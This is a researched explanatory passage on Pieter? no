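De Ketelaere went on to study the conversation logs of several people who had become emotionally dependent on chatbots. She also examined their data exports, the files a company sends to a user who asks for a copy of the data it holds on them. De Tijd reported her findings on 28 February 2026, under a headline that spoke of experiments without consent:

| What she found in the files | What she concluded |
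|---|---|
| Different model versions within one conversation | ChatGPT switches models, which changes the tone of its answers |
| The terms "experiment", "test" and "make hidden from user" | OpenAI runs experiments on its users |
| Classifications of users' emotions | OpenAI classifies emotions without users' knowledge or consent |

The first conclusion is largely correct, and OpenAI had announced the practice. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a router, a program that sends each message to either a fast model or a slower one. The next month it said it would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to the slower models because they follow safety rules more reliably. So a dependent user who confides something painful may well get a reply from a different model. In De Ketelaere's files, this safety measure could look like manipulation.

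She still has a point that a sudden change in a chatbot's manner of speaking can hurt someone who has come to rely on it, and most people will not see a blog post about routers when it happens. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, so many users complained about losing the older model's warmer tone that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. However, a change of model in a file does not by itself prove that the tone changed. She would have to compare the replies before and after each switch.

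Software companies constantly run A/B tests, in which they divide users at random between two versions of a product and compare what the two groups do. A file might contain the word "experiment" because the user saw a new button or because the user talked to a model with a new personality, and only the second has much to do with dependence. OpenAI has tested personalities. After withdrawing its flattering update in April 2025, it said it had first tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. De Ketelaere is right that OpenAI experiments on users, but the words she found don't show that it was experimenting with their attachment.

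The label "Make hidden from user" is weak evidence of wrongdoing on its own. ChatGPT exports have long used a similar label for routine background text, such as developers' instructions and even instructions that users wrote themselves. The label might also conceal something that a user ought to know, but someone would have to read the hidden text to find out.

In October 2025 OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. It could not have made this estimate without classifying conversations. A company has to detect distress before it can help a distressed user, but it could use the same classification to choose an advertisement or a more engaging reply. The estimate doesn't show why OpenAI classifies conversations, but it is a reason to ask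 how long the company keeps the results. Christakis reviewed five providers and found that safety scores may be kept for seven years.

Her criticism is most persuasive on consent. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that OpenAI obtained ethics board approval and participants' explicit, informed consent for its 2025 study with MIT. For ordinary product tests, OpenAI relies on general terms that few people read. There are good practical reasons not to ask permission for every new button, but they are much weaker when a company tests the personality of a program that some users treat as their closest friend.

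De Ketelaere's book *The Chatbot Trap* grew out of this work. The Dutch edition, *Loop niet in de val van de chatbot*, appeared in March 2026 and combines her research with users' accounts of how chatbots kept them attached. Such accounts can show how dependence develops over months, which is easy to miss with a questionnaire. But the people who contact a well-known critic of chatbots have mostly had a bad experience. She also concentrated on dependent users, and without the same files from ChatGPT users who aren't dependent, she cannot tell whether the labels are connected with dependence.

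### What controlled studies show

OpenAI began to study emotional attachment to ChatGPT only after outside testers of a new voice function told the chatbot "I'll miss you" when their work ended, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The company then set up a trial with MIT. One of the researchers was Pattie Maes, who in 2023 had shared De Ketelaere's wish for caution.

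*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes the trial, in which 981 participants used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three formats (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which made nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, and emotional dependence and problematic use from 1 to 5. Participants also reported how much they socialised with other people.

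The assigned voice and type of conversation made no significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot longer were lonelier, socialised less and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, though these differences were small. Because the researchers did not assign the amount of use, we can't tell whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonely people used ChatGPT more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it.

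According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, people who tend to get attached in relationships, and those who saw the AI as a friend, were more likely to experience negative effects. The trial gives no reason to blame these users. Many products are more dangerous to some people than to others, and manufacturers are still responsible for knowing about those differences. La Libre's headline of 2 March 2026 quoted De Ketelaere objecting to the message that victims had misused the chatbots.

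A smaller trial did have a control group. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 183 people for 21 days. One group chatted with a companion for ten minutes a day while the other played word games. Overall, the companion had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. Participants who saw the companion as more human reported larger effects on their relationships, which fits De Ketelaere's concern about anthropomorphism but doesn't prove that the effects were harmful. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

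*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* cites some evidence in favour of chatbots. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that companion chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as contact with a person did, mainly because users felt heard. This comfort may be the first step towards dependence, or it may just help someone through a bad evening. In a two-week trial published in 2026, however, contact with a randomly chosen fellow student reduced loneliness more than contact with a supportive chatbot did.

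None of these trials could have detected a case like Pierre's. If OpenAI's figure of 0.15% applied to the 981 participants in its trial with MIT, one or two of them would have shown signs of heightened attachment, and serious harm would have been much rarer. The participants were paid volunteers, and many used the chatbot for only a few minutes a day, while Pierre talked to Eliza morning and night. De Ketelaere's cases show that severe dependence occurs, which an average over a few hundred people could easily hide. They don't show how common it is, or how many of those users would have been just as unhappy without a chatbot.

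## What does she advise the public, schools, businesses and lawmakers to do?

De Ketelaere wants people to learn roughly how chatbots work, companies to think before they buy, and governments to enforce existing laws and add stricter ones. She has not called for a ban. Her advice is most detailed for businesses and lawmakers and least detailed for schools.

### The public

After the Eliza case, De Ketelaere told Lovens that large-scale awareness campaigns had become urgent. She named doctors, psychiatrists and psychologists first, and then the general public. This order makes sense because most people who see a general campaign will never become dependent on a chatbot. Psychologists already see many of the people at risk, and can ask them whether they talk to a chatbot and how often.

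She warned everyone else that people who open a chatbot run "a great risk of being manipulated". The trials with ordinary users don't support a warning that broad. Someone who hears it and then uses ChatGPT for recipes without any trouble may ignore the next warning too.

In 2021, she told La Libre Belgique that AI must become everyone's business. She said people did not all need to become experts, but they should understand the general principles and the consequences. For a chatbot, this might mean knowing that it predicts likely text, can be wrong, and doesn't miss its users when they're away.

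4TU.Ethics' *I know very well, but all the same…*, a post of 18 November 2026 on the blog of a Dutch network of technology ethicists, argues that such knowledge is necessary but won't protect people. It opens with an anecdote about the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who in the 1960s wrote the original ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist. His secretary had watched him build it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. The post concludes that the problem often lies in what people want rather than what they know. The anecdote is weaker evidence than it looks, since people also close the door to write in a diary. But the post's point is plausible, because a lonely person can know exactly how a chatbot works and still want its company.

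On the podcast Pondering AI, De Ketelaere compares chatbots with wine. She can drink a glass and stop, but somebody in a difficult period may not be able to. She also compares AI with the car, which became safer through driving licences, road signs and seat belts. In this comparison, literacy is like the driving licence. A seat belt also protects a driver who makes a mistake, and the equivalent for a companion chatbot might be a rule that it may not beg users to stay.

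Awareness campaigns can work against the people they are meant to help, because a company can blame a user who was warned. De Ketelaere objected to this kind of blame in La Libre in March 2026.

Times Higher Education's *While we worry about plagiarism, AI coaches suicide. Here’s how to respond* distinguishes skill with the tools, such as writing good prompts, from a broader literacy that includes recognising when a chatbot becomes manipulative or harmful. The broader literacy seems more useful for a campaign to teach. It may not stop a user from wanting comfort, but it could help a friend or a doctor notice that something is wrong.

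### Schools

On 12 October 2023 De Ketelaere gave a talk in Merelbeke, near Ghent, called "AI: The good, the bad and the ugly". The announced subject was the history of generative AI, its value for companies and its risks. According to the flyer, Dwengo's *AI* (2023), tickets cost €20 and all the proceeds went to Dwengo, a non-profit that helps teachers bring programming, robotics and AI into the classroom, so she was raising money for schools more than advising them.

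Her advice to schools comes through SAICC. On Pondering AI she says the group supports initiatives for schools, parents and educators. To help adults talk to children, they explain, for example, that Snapchat switches on a companion chatbot automatically, and what it can mean if a child spends more and more time online. This is useful because a parent who would worry about an app that advertises an artificial girlfriend may not think to ask about Snapchat. The advice doesn't cover whether pupils may use ChatGPT for an essay.

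She is less convincing about what technology has already done to teenagers. She says on the podcast that playing Monopoly with a 16-year-old has become "horrible" because teenagers used to digital devices can't see that another player has a strategy. This is an anecdote about devices in general, so it is weak evidence about chatbots.

### Businesses

The headline of De Ketelaere's Trends Talk interview in May 2026 quoted her as saying that buying licences is the easy part of adopting AI. De Ketelaere's *(Gen)AI* (2026), the slides for a talk to a business audience in Limburg eleven days earlier, gives ten rules for the rest:

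| Heading | Her rules, in brief |
|---|---|
| Planet | 1. Give the planet the same weight as the profit from AI. |
| People | 2. Remember that AI is advanced statistics. 3. Stay critical of the results. 4. Ask for transparency in every system. 5. Invest in hybrid systems that can reason, and don't just add data. 6. Expect customers to form relationships with technology. |
| Profit | 7. Start with a problem, not with an AI project. 8. Understand the whole process, not just one task. 9. Take responsibility without waiting for the AI Act. 10. Appoint an AI translator who reports to the chief executive. |

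The eighth rule explains the remark about licences. Her diagram divides a job into processes and each process into tasks, only some of which an AI system takes over or supports. She also lists costs that companies forget: retraining, energy, fixing problems, maintenance and possible future taxes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company handles 1,000 invoices a month. An employee spends five minutes typing in each one, five minutes comparing it with the order and ten minutes getting a manager to approve it. An AI system takes over the typing. At €40 an hour, this appears to save about €3,330 a month, so after paying €500 for licences the company expects to gain about €2,830. But the system misreads one invoice in ten, and each mistake takes ten minutes to fix, which reduces the average saving per invoice from five minutes to four. The monthly saving falls to about €2,670. Retraining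 and maintenance cost another €1,500 a month, so the company gains only about €670. The invoices also still have to wait for a manager's approval.

An AI translator could have found this out in advance by talking to the employee, the manager and the engineers. In World AI Cannes' *AI Leader Voices*, De Ketelaere blames many misconceptions about AI on a "Babylonian speech confusion" between research, business, government and society. Her slide on translators gives examples of the jargon, including average revenue per user, a legal clause on sensitive personal data and a measure of carbon intensity. If the translator reports to the chief executive, the department that wants to buy the system can't easily ignore an inconvenient answer. A small company probably can't afford to hire someone for this, but it can give the task to an existing employee.

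In her slides, her fourth rule for businesses is to read model cards, but she complains elsewhere that people outside the AI business can't understand them. A translator in the company could also read the cards and explain to colleagues what they mean for their work.

Some of the slides are out of date. In one, she illustrates AI's lack of common sense with a chatbot that gives training advice for running from Brussels to New York without mentioning the ocean. A 2026 model is unlikely to make this mistake, and an audience that laughs at it may be less alert to errors that sound sensible. In her fifth rule, she assumes that models can't reason without help from another kind of system, which is hard to defend now that language models find new mathematical proofs.

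Her water figure is also doubtful. She gives 10 millilitres per query and 383 billion litres a year for 105 billion queries. Those figures are consistent only if people make 105 billion queries every day, about 42 times the daily number OpenAI gave for ChatGPT in July 2025.

The sixth rule is more original, because few business presentations warn companies that customers may become attached to their chatbots. De Ketelaere says on Pondering AI that some customers tell online shops' chatbots about their entire personal lives. She adds that some European workers no longer have lunch with their colleagues because they would rather ask ChatGPT about personal matters. She doesn't say how many customers or workers do this, but a company could easily check whether its own customers confide in its chatbot and decide what the chatbot should answer.

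### The open letter and the complaints

De Ketelaere was asking for rules on AI well before the Eliza case. In De Tijd in December 2020, she and Axel Nackaerts, a colleague at IMEC, called for an energy label for AI systems. The Eliza case gave her a more urgent reason. The Brussels Times' *Belgian man commits suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* reported that the man's family had spoken with Mathieu Michel, the secretary of state for digitalisation, the week before. The headline is mistaken, as the chatbot was Eliza.

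In an open letter in La Libre on 29 March 2023, De Ketelaere, Coeckelbergh and three legal scholars (Nathalie Smuha, Pierre Dewitte and Yves Poullet) asked for legal safeguards against manipulative AI. They argued that telling users they are talking to a machine isn't enough, because people react emotionally to a realistic conversation even when they know this. So De Ketelaere already supported much of the 4TU argument more than three years before the post appeared.

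Smuha and Dewitte also joined SAICC. SAICC's *About us* lists Thomas Ghys, who runs a privacy audit company, as the fourth member and says the group uses existing regulations to hold companies accountable. In *The risks of AI companion chatbots*, Dewitte explains that the group didn't wait for the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, because he expected no final text before the end of 2023 and no enforcement before 2026. The group chose Chai because the company left much of the responsibility for safety to independent developers, whom it rewarded for keeping users engaged. Dewitte also quotes one of Chai's founders, who admitted on Reddit that the company had "not thought about" privacy.

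Dewitte and De Ketelaere sent the first complaint to the Belgian Data Protection Authority on 15 April 2023. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a company with a European head office mostly answers to the authority in the country where that office is. SAICC argued that Chai had no office in the EU, so the Belgian authority could act alone. The complaint said Chai's privacy policy didn't mention that it processed the content of users' conversations, and asked for an investigation of everything Chai did with personal data. It also asked the authority to examine the mass collection of public web pages for training language models. That request concerned practically the whole industry, and may have made a fairly simple case against one app harder to handle.

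The complaint states that a Chai chatbot "will also remember information shared by the user in previous conversations". This is awkward for De Ketelaere, who had told Lovens eighteen days earlier that Eliza lied when it claimed to remember.

SAICC's *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* (2023) followed on 3 June. The group sent it to the Federal Public Service Economy, Belgium's economy ministry, and based it on consumer law. The argument has four parts:

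- **Safety.** Belgian law requires companies to offer products and services that are reasonably safe in normal or foreseeable use. No technical standard for chatbot safety existed, so SAICC relied on European guidelines. One set expects a company to assess the risks before it sells a product, and the group strongly doubted that Chai had done so.
- **Warnings.** Neither the website, the terms, the privacy statement nor the app stores adequately warned that the bots could produce false, sexual or violent messages. SAICC called this a breach of Chai's duty to inform customers and a misleading commercial practice.
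- **Friendship.** Chai advertised the bots as friends and didn't make clear enough that a computer produced the replies and could not have a genuine human relationship.
- **Minors.** The app was supposedly for people aged 17 and over, but children of any age could use it without their parents' consent.

The points about warnings and minors are the strongest, because an inspector could easily check both by reading the app store page and creating an account. The safety argument is harder to prove. SAICC inferred from the harmful messages that Chai had probably not assessed the risks, but Chai may have assessed them badly. The AI ethics guidelines that the group cited are also not binding. However, the general duty has the advantage of covering new products that have no specific rules yet.

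SAICC asked the ministry to open an investigation and consider whether the minister should take measures. Dewitte hoped the complaints would lead regulators to require a full risk assessment before a company may offer such a chatbot, a legal requirement in line with De Ketelaere's comparison of chatbots with medicines.

### Megan Garcia's visit to Brussels

In early 2025 De Ketelaere brought Megan Garcia to Brussels. Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide in Florida in 2024 after a relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, an American companion service. On 24 February De Ketelaere opened a session at a federal government department with a talk on the dangers of AI companions. Garcia then described her lawsuit to Belgian policymakers. She addressed the European Commission the next day.

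The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in March 2026 that De Ketelaere had asked the Commission for stricter rules and an official body that affected families can turn to. She also wants companies to be fully transparent about their systems. The official body is the most practical of the three requests. Pierre's family went to De Ketelaere, an engineer they had seen on television, and according to NRC's headline, emails from victims and relatives kept coming in. An official body could require a company to keep the conversation logs, which she cannot do. It could also collect cases systematically, so researchers would no longer depend on the people who happen to contact her.

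### What the AI Act says about chatbots

In March 2023 De Ketelaere told Lovens that the EU should place chatbots in the "unacceptable" or "high risk" category of the planned AI Act. An "unacceptable" rating would have meant a ban. Taken literally, her proposal also covered ChatGPT, but she was talking about manipulative bots like Eliza. The final Act bans certain practices, sets strict requirements for AI in fields such as recruitment and education, and requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but it does not place chatbots in general in either category.

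The ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique seriously impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

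A companion chatbot that makes users feel guilty when they say goodbye might meet the first condition, but ten extra minutes of conversation is not significant harm. Harm that builds up over months can count, though an inspector would need the private conversations to prove it and, as in Pierre's case, would have to establish whether the chatbot caused it. The disclosure rule is easier to enforce but achieves less, since Eliza could have complied with one line of text.

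The Act also doesn't adequately address De Ketelaere's discovery that OpenAI classifies users' emotions, because its rules on emotion recognition apply to systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice, and not to analysis of typed messages.

The EU changed the Act in 2026. According to *brAInfood*, a timeline from the Flemish knowledge centre Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij, most high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2028. So even if lawmakers had classed companions as high-risk, as De Ketelaere wanted, the requirements would probably not apply yet. The EU also weakened the duty on AI literacy, which never covered the general public. Companies must now help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that they know enough.

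A stricter change to the Act took effect on 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems that can produce sexual images of children or intimate images of people who have not consented. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, and systems where such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for chatbots that encourage suicide. It would fit SAICC's complaint better than the ban on manipulation, because nobody would have to prove that a company meant to manipulate anyone.

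California has more specific rules. SB 243, a state law signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a suicide prevention protocol, disclose that users are talking to AI and regularly remind minors of this (Bennett School, 2025). The protocol addresses De Ketelaere's complaint that the chatbot Eliza carried on as if nothing had happened.

### What existing law can do

De Ketelaere says on Pondering AI that consumer protection and other general laws could already regulate much of AI. She asks why an AI should be allowed to do something a human isn't. This argument works well for fraud but less well for companion chatbots, because no law forbids a person from being a needy friend. She also says that all companion platforms break privacy and consumer law, but two complaints about one company are far from enough to establish that.

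Italy has shown that regulators can at least use privacy law against these companies. OECD's *Italian Privacy Authority Fines Character.AI for Data Protection and Child Safety Failures* reports a fine of €158,000 in 2026 for inadequate safeguards for minors, insufficient age checks and late compliance with EU privacy rules. Some of SAICC's complaints about Chai are similar. But the fine is less than 1% of the €20 million that the GDPR allows even for a company with a small turnover. In 2025, the same authority fined the maker of Replika, another companion app, €5 million.

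Fines and temporary bans have not always changed the product much. Italy first acted against Replika in early 2023, and its maker stopped offering erotic role-play. Dewitte writes that the company later restored the feature for paying users, and he dismisses the age checks on Replika and ChatGPT as "window dressing". Privacy law is also poorly suited to addressing emotional dependence, since a company could verify every user's age, explain exactly what it does with the data and still design a bot that makes people feel guilty for leaving.

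The European Policy Centre, a think tank in Brussels, argues in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* that the harms and benefits of AI companions depend heavily on how companies design them, and that advertising gives companies a reason to encourage dependence. It recommends that the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law it expected to be proposed in late 2026, address those incentives directly. This would suit De Ketelaere's criticism of the "intimacy economy" better than a ban on chatbots, because companies could still offer companions but would have less to gain from making them hard to leave.
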